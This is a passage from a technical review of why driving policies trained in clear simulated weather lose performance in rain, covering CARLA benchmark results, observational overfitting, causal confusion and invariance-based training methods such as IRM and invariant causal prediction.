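The two losses also differ in how certain they are. If the ± figures are standard deviations across the three training runs, the standard error of the difference between clear noon and hard rain at noon is

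$$\sqrt{\frac{110^2+114^2}{3}}\approx 91\text{ m}$$

The measured difference is 166 metres, or 1.8 standard errors, which could easily be chance with three runs. The difference between clear noon and soft rain at sunset is 427 metres, or about 6.6 standard errors.

We can't tell from SAC's results whether rain makes a sunset worse, because 23 metres leaves almost no room for a further loss. On a wet road, moving from noon to sunset cut SCPL's distance by 52%, from 564 to 271 metres. Compared with the wet road alone, hard rain at noon cut it by 22%, and soft or medium rain at sunset cut it by about 10%. The light therefore mattered more than the rain for SCPL. SVEA is an exception, since soft rain at sunset reduced its distance from 125 to 22 metres.

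Light alone may not explain the loss, however. Sun and colleagues did not test a dry sunset, so their results cannot separate the effect of a low sun from the effect of its reflection in a wet road. In its training town, the CIRL driver, which had trained at clear sunset, reached 96% of its destinations at a dry, cloudy sunset and 64% at a wet one. That fits with wet roads and low light doing the most harm together, although the result reversed in the new town, which weakens the evidence.

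Reduced grip seems to have contributed little to the losses. Sun and colleagues describe some of the test roads as slippery, but SAC drove almost as far on a wet road at noon as on a dry one. Either the friction was the same on both roads, or the car rarely needed the extra grip on a highway.

An earlier experiment does not show the same pattern. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Touch What Matters*, used the same highway map and measured the share of drives that reached 100 metres. They ran 250 drives per weather, 50 for each of five random seeds. They did not name their training weather, which they took from earlier work. Their method, TLDA, alters only the parts of an image that have little effect on the policy's actions.

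| Weather | DrQ | SVEA | TLDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 24% | 49% | 52% |
| Wet road, noon | 0.8% | 8.8% | 18% |
| Soft rain, noon | 0.4% | 1.2% | 7.6% |
| Wet road, sunset | 0.8% | 1.6% | 9.2% |
| Medium rain, sunset | 0.0% | 5.2% | 12% |

Here a wet road at noon was enough to cut TLDA's score by 65%, SVEA's by 82% and DrQ's by 97%. On a wet road, scores were lower at sunset than at noon, as in Sun and colleagues' results. In rain, they were higher at sunset, and SVEA and TLDA both did better in medium rain at sunset than in soft rain at noon. Together, the two studies show at most that the amount of rain is a poor guide to the size of the loss. A policy that copes with simulated hard rain in full daylight may still fail in much lighter rain under a dark monsoon sky.

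Yuan, Ma and colleagues also measured how hard the cars crashed. TLDA's average crash intensity was lower in bad weather, falling from 1,862 in training to 975 in soft rain at noon, but the share of drives reaching 100 metres also fell, from 52% to 7.6%. The crashes were probably milder because cars that fail early have had less time to pick up speed, so a lower crash intensity doesn't necessarily mean the policy drove more safely in rain.

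### Results since 2024

Sun and colleagues' table appears to be the most recent direct measurement of how much performance a reinforcement-learning driver loses between clear weather and rain. Other recent papers address related questions. *Prompt-based Visual Alignment for Zero-shot Policy Transfer* (2024) tests a reinforcement-learning driver in several CARLA weathers, but its image-processing component is tuned on both clear noon and hard rain at noon, so heavy rain is not new to the driver. *Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges* (2025) trains a lane-keeping policy in snow, so it measures how well a policy can learn to drive in snow rather than how much a clear-weather policy would lose there.

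*Prompt-Driven Domain Adaptation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving via In-Context RL* (2025) compares drivers as the weather gets worse. In-context reinforcement learning improves a model through the contents of its prompt, without changing its weights. Its advantage over other prompting methods grew as the weather worsened, and in bad weather it had the best average safety and efficiency, though with slightly less comfort. The comparison ranks methods within the same weather, so it doesn't measure how much performance one frozen policy loses when the weather changes. It also lets the driver adapt, so it is not strictly a zero-shot test.

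Two studies measure transfer between towns. The lidar-based driver in *CORAL* (2026) succeeded in 99% of its drives in its training town and at least 68% in each of seven unfamiliar towns. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports much worse transfer for three competing drivers trained in one CARLA town, with average success rates between 5.8% and 14.3% in four others. The driver with the lowest success rate also had the slowest collisions, averaging 4.9 km/h against about 11 km/h for the other two, so a low success rate can again accompany mild crashes. These figures cover new streets and don't show how the same drivers would perform in rain.

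### Why the losses cannot be averaged

Sun and colleagues' study is the only one of the three highway studies that names clear weather as the training condition. Its four methods lost 10% to 35% in hard rain at noon and 62% to 93% in rain at sunset. The losses in *RL-ViGen* ranged from 28% to 95% in rain at sunset, and those in Yuan, Ma and colleagues' experiment ranged from 77% to 100% across the two rainy conditions.

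It would be a mistake to combine these into a typical loss. SVEA is the one method that all three studies tested, and its results show why:

| Study | Score | Wet road, noon | Rain at noon | Rain at sunset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan, Ma and colleagues | Share of drives reaching 100 m | 82% loss | 98% loss (soft) | 89% loss (medium) |
| Yuan, Yang and colleagues | Return | not tested | not tested | 28% loss (soft and hard) |
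| Sun and colleagues | Distance | 19% gain | 10% loss (hard) | 93% loss (soft), 86% loss (medium) |

The same method on a simulated highway lost 82% on a wet road in one study and gained 19% in another. Part of the gap comes from how each study measures performance. Suppose every drive ends at 110 metres in clear weather and at 90 metres in rain. The average distance falls by 18%, but the share of drives that reach 100 metres falls from 100% to zero. A return differs from both measures because it can combine progress with penalties for collisions and steering, as Sun and colleagues' reward does. It can also fall below zero, as CURL's did on the changed roads of *RL-ViGen*, a loss of 103%.

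Results are hard to compare across many other papers too. In their survey of CARLA studies, Delavari and colleagues list success rate, collision rate, lane deviation and driving score among the most common measures, and there is no general way to convert one into another.

The policies also differ in how far they drive in clear weather. SVEA lost only 10% in hard rain at noon, partly because it drove only 297 metres in clear weather. SAC lost 35% but still drove farther in the rain, 306 metres against SVEA's 268. The amount of training also varied, from 100,000 steps in the 2022 experiment to 200,000 in Sun and colleagues' and a million frames in *RL-ViGen*, and a half-trained policy may react to rain differently from a fully trained one. Two of the three studies do not specify the training weather, so the size of the weather change their policies faced is unknown.

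All three studies used 84-by-84-pixel images, in which a distant lane marking takes up a pixel or less. Larger policies with sharper cameras could lose less or fail in other ways, but these experiments cannot show which. None of the studies tested a policy trained in rain on the same routes, so it is unknown how much of the loss better training could recover.

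## Why does a change of appearance change what the policy does?

In Sun and colleagues' experiment, a plain SAC policy drove 472 metres at clear noon but only 23 metres at sunset on a wet road. The highway was the same and grip seems to have mattered little, so most of the loss probably came from the change in the image. The policy had probably learned to steer partly by visual features that correlate with the right action at noon but not in other light.

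### Any cue that earns reward will do

On a clear day, a policy can tell where its lane is from the painted line or from brightness. Dry asphalt is paler than a grass verge, so when the car drifts to the right, the right side of the picture darkens. A policy that steers towards the paler side will stay on the road and earn its reward, so training does not penalise the habit. Rain darkens asphalt, and once the road is darker than the grass, the same habit steers the car off the road.

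Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, gave this problem its name. They split an observation into two parts:

$$o=h\big(f(s),\,g_\theta(s)\big)$$

The part $f(s)$ has the same form in every setting, while $g_\theta(s)$ depends on the setting $\theta$. The function $h$ combines them into one image. For a car, $f$ would cover lane lines, vehicles and people, $g_\theta$ would cover shadows, glare and road brightness, and $\theta$ would be the weather. Sunlight is then a *nuisance factor*, meaning it changes the sensor readings but not the correct action. A policy overfits observationally when its actions depend on $g_\theta$.

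Song and colleagues' best-known example is the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where a policy earned reward for moving to the right. Maps of the pixels that most affected its actions highlighted the timer in the corner of the screen, which advances as the character does, and the clouds, which scroll backwards as he runs forwards. Song and colleagues then trained a policy with only the scoreboard visible, and it still reached the training target of 5,000 points. When they instead blacked out the scoreboard during training, the average score on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. These gains were larger than the variation between runs, which was about 40 points, but they closed little of the gap to 5,000. The scoreboard was only one of many misleading cues, and the unseen levels were also laid out differently.

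Song and colleagues also analysed a linear policy, for which exact results can be derived. If training covers many settings, the best policy gives the setting-specific part of the observation a weight of zero, but if training covers only one setting, many different policies are equally good, and most of them use that part.

A two-feature example shows which of these policies training finds. Let $x$ be the correct steering correction. Suppose the lane line gives the policy a signal $x$, and the brightness difference gives it a stronger signal, $3x$. The policy's action is

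$$a=k_1x+k_2(3x)$$

which is correct in clear weather whenever $k_1+3k_2=1$. If the penalty is the squared steering error and both weights start at zero, gradient descent raises each weight in proportion to the strength of its signal. It stops at $k_1=0.1$ and $k_2=0.3$, so 90% of the steering comes from brightness. When road and verge are equally dark, the brightness signal disappears and the car makes a tenth of the necessary correction. When the signal reverses, the action is $0.1x-0.9x=-0.8x$, and the car steers the wrong way.

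More training in clear weather does not help, because the error there is already zero. Song and colleagues proved more generally that gradient descent cannot remove the setting-specific component in a one-step linear problem. In their simulations, the gap between training and test also grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs. This is a problem for camera images, in which sky and road surface fill most of the pixels.

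A high training score does not show that a policy will perform well in new conditions. Song and colleagues trained 16 image networks on 100 levels of CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels. Thirteen reached the full score of 10 in training but scored between 3.0 and 6.5 on new levels. The four *RL-ViGen* methods fit the same pattern, with nearly equal training returns but very different returns in rain.

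### What a learner finds out by trying

A policy trained by reinforcement learning tries out its own actions, which lets it detect some false cues but not others. Research on imitation learning shows which ones it can detect.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a network that learns to brake by watching a human driver. Its camera also shows the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, nobody else presses the pedal, the light stays off and the car does not brake for a pedestrian. The network has mistaken an effect of braking for its cause. With the dashboard masked, it would have had less information and driven better.

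To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the observations in five simple control tasks and Atari games. Imitators given this extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, it improved predictions on held-out recordings but lowered the score in play. They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A policy that received the car's past path predicted the expert's actions better than one that did not, but it drove 46% less distance and needed more than twice as many interventions. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, treat low error on recordings combined with poor closed-loop driving as typical of causally confused policies.

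The control experiments are somewhat artificial because, as *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out, de Haan and colleagues inserted the misleading cue themselves. But similar cues occur naturally. A policy that receives several past images can infer its previous action and repeat it, and one that receives the car's speed can learn that a stopped car stays stopped.

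Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a robotics paper, notes that some earlier work rejected causal confusion as the cause and blamed feedback, in which a policy's own actions lead it into situations missing from the recordings. The paper describes the problem as unsolved under either name, because each known case has needed its own fix or costly expert help during training. The two explanations are compatible. In the dashboard example, the false cue does no harm until the network's own actions replace the expert's.

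Trial and error can correct the mistake of waiting for the brake light before braking. De Haan and colleagues trained one network that could act on any subset of its inputs, ran it with different subsets, and used only the total reward from each attempt to decide which inputs to keep. In two control tasks, this method found the true causes within tens of attempts. A driving policy trained by reinforcement learning gets the same kind of feedback. If it waits for the brake light, it hits the pedestrian and loses reward.

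The brightness cue passes this test. In the two-feature example, every policy with $k_1+3k_2=1$ takes the same action on every clear-weather image. These policies produce the same drives and the same return, so clear-weather driving cannot distinguish a policy that uses the lane line from one that uses brightness. Exploration changes the car's position and speed but not the colour of the road. To expose the bad cue, training would have to vary the weather while keeping the car in the same place. Then only a policy that uses a relation that holds in every weather (a causal invariance) would keep earning reward.

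The number of training weathers needed depends partly on the network. Song and colleagues trained three networks on only the setting-specific half of an artificial image, so that a network could succeed only by memorising every setting. The first could memorise 30 settings but not 50, the second could memorise 2 but not 5, and the third, which had the most parameters, could not memorise even 2. The settings were random patterns, so these counts can't be read as numbers of weathers, but they suggest that some networks could learn a separate set of bad cues for each of several weathers.

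### From a small steering error to a crash

A weaker correction need not cause a crash, because the car gets another chance to correct itself a moment later. Suppose the slope of the road pushes the car 5 centimetres to the side every second, and the policy removes a share $p$ of its current offset $x_t$ from the lane centre:

$$x_{t+1}=(1-p)\,x_t+5\text{ cm}$$

In clear weather, let $p$ be 0.5. The car then settles 10 centimetres from the centre. The outcome in rain depends on how much of the correction survives:

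| What happens to the brightness cue | $p$ | Path of the car, starting 10 cm off centre |
|---|---|---|
| Weakens, so half the correction survives | 0.25 | settles at 20 cm |
| Disappears, so a tenth survives | 0.05 | passes 50 cm after 12 seconds and drifts towards 1 m |
| Reverses | −0.4 | passes 1 m after 5 seconds |

In the first case, the car stays well inside a highway lane and its score may not fall. This could be one reason the losses in CARLA ranged from zero to nearly total. Even in the second case, an open-loop test would show only a small error. On a recording in which the car is 10 centimetres off centre, the policy corrects by 5 centimetres in clear weather and 0.5 in rain, an error of 4.5 centimetres. In closed loop, the same fault eventually moves the car a metre.

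The example is also too favourable to the policy, because it keeps $p$ constant. When the car is a metre off centre, the camera views the lane from an unusual angle, and the policy's output may get worse. A policy trained by imitation has hardly any examples of such positions because, as de Haan and colleagues explain, the expert's actions determined which states appear in its training data. A policy trained by reinforcement learning has practised recovering from its own mistakes, but only in clear weather, so in rain it may have to recover using the same cues that caused the mistake.

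### Six policies, with the pedestrian removed or the lights turned down

Recent policies are far larger than the networks in these experiments. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether six of them respond more to a pedestrian or to the lighting. Five had trained mainly on real driving, and the sixth, SimLingo, had trained in CARLA. They took 236 recorded moments in Boston and Singapore from the nuScenes dataset, each with a pedestrian near the car, and made two edited versions of each, one with the pedestrian removed and one darkened, tinted blue and with noise added. The darkening alone reduces a grey pixel from half of full brightness to about a tenth.

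Each policy then planned a path for the next 2.5 seconds from the original image ($X^O$), the image without the pedestrian ($X^R$) and the night-style image ($X^N$). Yang, Huang and colleagues measured the average distance between the planned positions:

$$F=\operatorname{mean}_t\lVert X^O_t-X^R_t\rVert,\qquad I=\operatorname{mean}_t\lVert X^O_t-X^N_t\rVert$$

$F$ is the effect of the pedestrian and $I$ is the effect of the lighting. The ratio in the table is the average $F$ divided by the average $I$, so a policy that responds mainly to the pedestrian should score well above 1.

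| Policy | Reinforcement-learning stage | Pedestrian effect ÷ lighting effect (95% interval) | Change in planned speed in the dark version | Change in distance from the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | no | 0.23 (0.17–0.30) | +37% | −0.37 m |
| LTF | none described | 0.23 (0.19–0.28) | +12% | −0.24 m |
| SimLingo | none described | 0.23 (0.18–0.29) | +16% | −0.47 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | yes | 0.25 (0.16–0.35) | −2% | +0.03 m |
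| AutoVLA | unclear for this version | 0.44 (0.33–0.55) | −0.3% | +0.005 m |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | yes | 0.47 (0.37–0.58) | −8% | +0.15 m |

The change in lighting moved every policy's plan at least twice as far as the pedestrian did. After examining the Boston images, Yang, Huang and colleagues registered seven predictions for Singapore. The prediction that lighting would again have a larger effect than the pedestrian held for all five policies. Three other predictions failed, including one that the exact scores would carry over, so the ratios are less dependable than the finding that lighting had the larger effect.

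A low ratio can mean a strong response to lighting, a weak response to the pedestrian, or both. The response to the pedestrian was certainly weak. At an input speed of 8 m/s (29 km/h), SimLingo's plans collided with the pedestrian's recorded path in 40.5% of cases when the image showed the pedestrian and 36.6% when it did not. For the other five policies, removing the pedestrian changed the collision rate by at most 3 percentage points. How often a plan hit the pedestrian depended mostly on how far the policy planned to drive. DiffusionDrive planned to cover half the distance the human driver had covered and rarely reached the pedestrian, while SimLingo planned to cover more than twice that driver's distance.

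A small $F$ is sometimes correct, because many pedestrians near a road require no reaction. A large $F$ also does not prove that a plan is safe. *ExceptionDrive* (2026), a benchmark that inserts hazards into real driving scenes, makes the same point about its own measure of how far a plan shifts. Yang, Huang and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test on 246 scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. Across the six policies and several input speeds, they found 787 cases in which the plan made without seeing the pedestrian came within a metre of them. Seeing the pedestrian shifted the plan by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance in only 15 of these cases (1.9%).

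The lighting result is open to a different objection, because a careful driver might well slow down when the picture gets this dark, even though Yang, Huang and colleagues call the darkening irrelevant to the correct plan. The edit also hid some pedestrians. A separate detector found them in all of the original images but in only 90% of the dark ones. When the researchers kept only the dark images in which the detector still found the pedestrian, the ratios rose to between 0.30 and 0.64, still below 1. Caution also cannot explain why three policies planned to drive faster and closer to the pedestrian in the dark. DiffusionDrive's original plans were so short that a 37% increase probably left them shorter than the human's, but SimLingo's were already too long.

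Two of the six policies definitely had a reinforcement-learning stage. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) made *DiffusionDriveV2* by taking DiffusionDrive, which had learned by imitation, and training it further with rewards on recorded NAVSIM scenes. The model card for NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) also lists reinforcement learning after the main training. Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2025) describe training *AutoVLA* by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, but Yang, Huang and colleagues say only that the version they tested was trained on a mixture of two datasets, so it is unclear whether that version went through the second stage. They mention no reinforcement learning for LTF or SimLingo. LTF is derived from TransFuser, a planner trained by imitation.

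Reinforcement learning may not explain why DiffusionDrive's successor, DiffusionDriveV2, had twice its ratio and slowed down in the dark. DiffusionDriveV2 was also the only policy with a lidar, and the darkening did not change the lidar data. Alpamayo 1.5, which also had a reinforcement-learning stage, has about the same ratio as the three lowest policies, though it did not speed up. DiffusionDriveV2's reinforcement-learning stage also differed from learning to drive by trial and error. The policy tried different paths through a recorded scene and received a score for each, but the images stayed as the camera had recorded them, so the policy did not explore changes in appearance.

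These results do not measure driving in monsoon rain, because the images had no added rain and uniform darkening does not reproduce the reflections, streaks and smeared glass of a real storm. It is also unclear whether any of the six policies was trained only in clear weather. AutoVLA, for example, was trained partly on nuScenes, in which about a fifth of the training and validation scenes are rainy. The test was also open-loop, so the results do not show whether a car whose planned path shifted when the image was darkened would have corrected its course a moment later or crashed.

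## What are causal invariances, and why might they carry over from clear weather to rain?

A causal invariance is a relation between causes and an outcome that stays the same when other parts of the world change. One example is the relation between the lane's position and the correct steering. Rain darkens the asphalt but does not move the lane, so a policy that steers by the lane can still do so in rain. Several training methods search for such relations by comparing training environments, such as clear noon and clear evening.

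### A causal graph for driving

A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The direct causes of a variable are its parents. A small graph for driving needs five variables: the road layout $L$, the other road users $U$, the weather $W$, the camera image $O$ and the correct action $A$. Two equations describe the arrows:

$$A\leftarrow f(L,U),\qquad O\leftarrow g(L,U,W,N)$$

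$N$ stands for random sensor noise. The arrow in each equation means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side. The layout and the road users determine both the correct action and the image, while the weather affects only the image. Some objects in the image don't affect the correct action. *Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) defines a causal agent as one whose presence directly affects the car's behaviour, which would exclude a car parked behind a fence.

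A change of weather is an intervention on $W$ that gives it a new value and leaves $f$ and $g$ unchanged. The image then changes, but the correct action does not. The principle that the other equations stay fixed is called autonomy or modularity, and *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) builds a statistical method on it. The principle is most plausible when the mechanisms are physically separate. Raindrops scatter light on its way to the camera, but they do not change whether a car should brake for a child on a crossing.

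The policy receives only $O$, so it has to infer $L$ and $U$ from the image, and this reverse relation is less stable. For example, the probability that a dark patch on the road is an obstacle depends on what else makes dark patches, which in rain includes puddles.

The small graph leaves out the effect of rain on grip. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph in which weather is part of a scene context, with arrows to both the car's perception and its plan. This is more realistic for a monsoon, because a car must brake earlier on a wet road. Adding the friction coefficient $\mu$ as a third parent of the action, $A\leftarrow f(L,U,\mu)$, makes the mechanism fixed again, because the formula for braking distance, $v^2/2\mu g$, is the same in all weather. But a policy that has only driven at $\mu=0.7$ cannot have learned how the action depends on $\mu$. Methods that look for invariance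 are therefore better suited to the observation shift, for which the small graph is adequate.

### The shape and the shadow

Suppose a car has to decide whether there is an obstacle ahead, and there is one half the time. It has two cues, each reading either "obstacle" or "clear". The shape cue is right 85% of the time in all weather. The shadow cue is right 95% of the time at clear noon and 90% on a clear evening. In overcast rain there are no shadows, so the shadow cue always reads "clear". In clear weather, each cue is equally reliable with and without an obstacle, and their errors are independent.

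| Weather | Shape correct | Shadow correct | Obstacles that the shape rule misses | Obstacles that the shadow rule misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear noon (training) | 85% | 95% | 15% | 5% |
| Clear evening (training) | 85% | 90% | 15% | 10% |
| Overcast rain (test) | 85% | 50% | 15% | 100% |

With equal amounts of training data from noon and evening, the shadow rule is right 92.5% of the time, so a learner that maximises its training score will select it. In rain the same rule misses every obstacle and is right half the time only because half the roads are empty.

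A learner given both cues can still fail in rain. In the combined training data, a shadow reading changes the odds of an obstacle by a factor of $92.5/7.5\approx12.3$, and a shape reading by $85/15\approx5.7$, so the shadow outweighs the shape when they disagree. If the car detects an obstacle's shape in the rain but no shadow, the learned odds of an obstacle are $5.7/12.3\approx0.46$, a probability of 31%. A car that brakes only above 50% will hit the obstacle, while one that brakes at 25% would avoid it, so the outcome also depends on how the reward weighs a crash against needless braking.

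Choosing the rule with the best worst-case training score also fails, because it selects the shadow rule, whose lower score of 90% is above the shape rule's 85%. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) shows that worst-case training generally amounts to minimising a weighted average of the training errors, which still rewards an unstable cue.

Comparing the two clear environments shows that the shadow cue's reliability changes. When the shadow cue indicates an obstacle, there is one 95% of the time at noon and 90% of the time in the evening. For the shape cue, the figure is 85% in both. Only the light has changed, so the relation between shadows and obstacles must depend on the light. With noon data alone, the learner would have figures of 95% for shadow and 85% for shape, but no indication of which would stay the same in different light. Shuffling the noon and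 evening images into one dataset removes the same evidence, which is why Arjovsky and colleagues object to the common practice of shuffling data from different sources.

The comparison needs enough data. With $n$ readings of "obstacle" from the shadow cue in each environment, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95\times0.05+0.90\times0.10}{n}}$$

That is 3.7 percentage points for 100 readings, so a true difference of 5 points could easily be mistaken for chance. For 1,000 readings it is 1.2 points, and a 5-point difference is clear.

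Neither environment contains rain, but it is reasonable to expect the shape cue to work there because it did not change when the light did, while the shadow cue changed even between two kinds of clear weather. This is not guaranteed, because, as Guo and colleagues point out, a misleading cue that is equally reliable in every training environment also passes the comparison.

### Testing every set of cues

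Peters and colleagues turned this comparison into a procedure called invariant causal prediction. It assumes that a target $Y$ depends on some set $S^*$ of the available predictors in the same way in every environment $e$. In the linear case, leaving out the constant term,

$$Y^e=X^e\beta^*+\varepsilon^e$$

where the coefficients $\beta^*$ are zero for every predictor outside $S^*$. The noise $\varepsilon^e$ has the same distribution in every environment and is independent of the predictors in $S^*$. The predictors $X^e$ themselves can change in any way, and nobody needs to know what changed them. The one ban is on interventions that act on $Y$ directly.

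The procedure goes through every possible set $S$ of predictors. In the faster of its two versions, it fits one regression to all the data using only the predictors in $S$, then tests whether the leftover errors have the same mean and variance in every environment. It rejects a set if they differ at significance level $\alpha$. The output contains only the predictors that appear in every surviving set:

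$$\hat S=\bigcap_{S\text{ not rejected}}S$$

With probability at least $1-\alpha$, this output contains no predictor from outside $S^*$. This is because the true set $S^*$ passes the test with at least that probability, and when it passes, the intersection is a subset of $S^*$.

The procedure gives this guarantee but often identifies no causes. With a single environment, there is nothing to compare, so even the empty set survives and the output is empty. The output is also empty in the obstacle example with two environments. The empty set survives because obstacles are present half the time at both noon and evening. The shape cue also survives, while the shadow cue and the pair of cues fail. The output is the intersection of the surviving sets, which is empty because one of them is the empty set.

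Varying the traffic between environments, as well as the light, could fix this. Suppose the target is whether a human driver brakes, and the driver reacts to the shape, braking 85% of the time when there is one and 15% of the time when there is not. If shapes appear in half the noon scenes but only 30% of the evening scenes, the driver brakes in 50% of noon scenes and 36% of evening scenes. The empty set and the shadow cue alone then fail. The shape cue survives both alone and with the shadow cue, so it is the only predictor in every surviving set, and the procedure identifies it as a cause.

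This search is impractical for camera images because the number of sets doubles with each added predictor. Twenty predictors give about a million sets, and an 84-by-84 image has 7,056 pixels. Pixels are also the wrong variables because, as Arjovsky and colleagues argue, causation happens between the objects in front of the camera. A method for images therefore has to learn its own variables.

### Making invariance part of the training objective

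Arjovsky and colleagues' method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), learns a representation $\Phi$ of the image together with a rule $w$ that turns the representation into a prediction. The same rule must be the best possible one in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{for every }e$$

Here $R^e$ is the average error in environment $e$. The constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own, which makes the whole problem very hard to solve. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty:

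$$\min_\Phi\sum_e\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

The number $w$ now multiplies the prediction and is fixed at 1. If raising or lowering $w$ would reduce the error in some environment, the prediction is not optimal there, and the gradient measures how far from optimal it is. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly this counts relative to accuracy.

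To see how the penalty works in the obstacle example, we can write each cue and the correct answer as $+1$ for "obstacle" and $-1$ for "clear", and use the squared error. The best shadow rule for the combined data is 0.85 times the cue. The best multiplier is 0.90 for noon alone and 0.80 for evening alone, so the shadow rule's gradient is $-0.085$ at noon and $+0.085$ in the evening. The best shape rule is 0.70 times the cue in both environments, so its gradient is zero in both.

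| Rule | Error, noon plus evening | Penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 × shadow | 0.56 | 0.014 |
| 0.70 × shape | 1.02 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 2.00 | 0 |

When $\lambda$ exceeds about 32, the shape rule has a lower total than the shadow rule. The rule that always outputs zero also avoids the penalty, but its error is nearly twice the shape rule's, so IRM does not return the kind of empty answer that invariant causal prediction did. No linear mixture of the two cues avoids the penalty in both environments, so as $\lambda$ grows, the best linear rule approaches the shape rule.

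IRM requires the relation between the features and the target to be stable across environments. Some older methods instead require the features themselves to have similar distributions in every environment, which can make them discard a true cause. For example, if pedestrians are more common at noon than in the evening, a feature that detects pedestrians will be distributed differently in the two environments, even though the need to brake for a pedestrian is the same.

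Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on artificial data from eight variants of a linear causal model, with three training environments. IRM recovered the causal weights more accurately than ordinary training or invariant causal prediction in every variant. Their image test, Coloured MNIST, closely resembles the example of the shape and the shadow. The classifier must tell whether a handwritten digit is below five, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. Its colour predicts the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test. Ordinary training on the combined data therefore favours colour, and a classifier that follows colour is wrong 90% of the time in the test.

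The theory asks for many environments. For a linear model with $d$ input features and a representation of rank $r$ (roughly, one that keeps $r$ independent combinations of them), the proof needs about

$$d-r+\frac{d}{r}$$

sufficiently different training environments. With 50 features and a rank of 10, that is 45. Arjovsky and colleagues call this pessimistic, because two environments were often enough in their experiments, as they are in the obstacle example. They could not prove a similar result for non-linear models, which include the neural networks that drive from camera images. No theorem therefore tells an engineer how many kinds of clear weather are enough.

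### From one decision to a whole drive

Invariant causal prediction and IRM both predict one target from one observation. In driving, each action also affects later observations and rewards. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to this case with a family of decision processes, or environments, that share the hidden states $s$, the actions $a$, the transitions $p(s'\mid s,a)$ and the reward. The environments differ only in the emission function $q_e(x\mid s)$, which generates the observation $x$ from the state in environment $e$. If each weather condition is one environment, this formally describes a pure observation shift.

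The model is named after its block assumption, which is that no two states can produce the same observation. Every image then contains enough information, in principle, to identify the state. A lorry completely hidden by spray would break this assumption.

Zhang, Lyle and colleagues then explain that a policy needs more than the parents of the reward, because it maximises reward over time. In their example, a cart balances a pole. The reward depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but predicting later rewards also requires both velocities. On a road, a collision penalty depends on the gap to the car in front, the future gap depends on that car's speed, and that speed may depend on a traffic light. The policy needs all of these variables, which are the causal ancestors of the reward. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a representation containing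 exactly the reward's causal ancestors preserves the rewards and transitions in every environment of the family, including those absent from training.

Their linear algorithm finds the ancestors by working backwards. It applies invariant causal prediction to the reward, then to each variable that this step names, and continues until no new variables appear. For images, they train a network instead. One encoder, $\phi$, represents what all environments share, and another represents what is specific to each. The objective is

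$$J=J_D+\alpha_R J_R-\alpha_C H\big(C(\phi)\big)$$

where $J_D$ is the error in predicting the next observation from both encodings and $J_R$ is the error in predicting the reward from the shared one. $C$ is a classifier that tries to identify the environment from the shared encoding, and $H$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of its guess. Training rewards $\phi$ for keeping the classifier uncertain. In driving, a good shared encoding would help to predict the traffic and the reward without revealing whether the image came from noon or evening.

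The experiments used simulated robots. In one, a two-legged "cheetah" ran in front of a plain background, with two colours in training and two new ones in the test. The method predicted more accurately on the new colours when trained on both original colours than when trained on only one, which gave it no way to separate the background from the body. In another, a policy learned to swing up a pole with extra inputs that copied the true state, multiplied by 1 in one training environment and by 2 in the other. The true state carried some noise but the copies did not, which encouraged the policy to rely on the copies. When the multiplier rose to 3 in the test, performance dropped much less from training to test with the new method than with SAC, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, trained on the combined data. Both results support the idea that invariance can help a policy transfer,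 but the changes were far simpler than rain on a street.

### Images with the same future

Bisimulation offers another way to decide which differences between images matter. Two states are bisimilar if every action brings the same immediate reward in both and leads to equivalent next states with the same probabilities. Exact equality is rare, so researchers use a distance:

$$d(s_i,s_j)=\max_a\Big[(1-c)\,\lvert R(s_i,a)-R(s_j,a)\rvert+c\,W_1\big(P(\cdot\mid s_i,a),P(\cdot\mid s_j,a);d\big)\Big]$$

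The number $c$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future differences count. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance, measured by $d$, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The definition is recursive because two states are far apart if their rewards differ now or if they lead to states that are far apart.

A camera may record a lorry 40 metres ahead in dry air or through a wet lens. If grip and traffic are the same, every action has the same consequences in both cases, so the distance between the two states is zero however different the images look. An empty road looks much more like the dry-air image but is farther from it. The reward may be the same for now, but accelerating will soon lead to a crash only if the lorry is there. A hazard therefore affects the distance before it affects the reward. For example, if $c=0.9$ and two states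 with equal rewards lead with certainty to states one unit apart, the distance between them is 0.9. One step earlier, it is 0.81.

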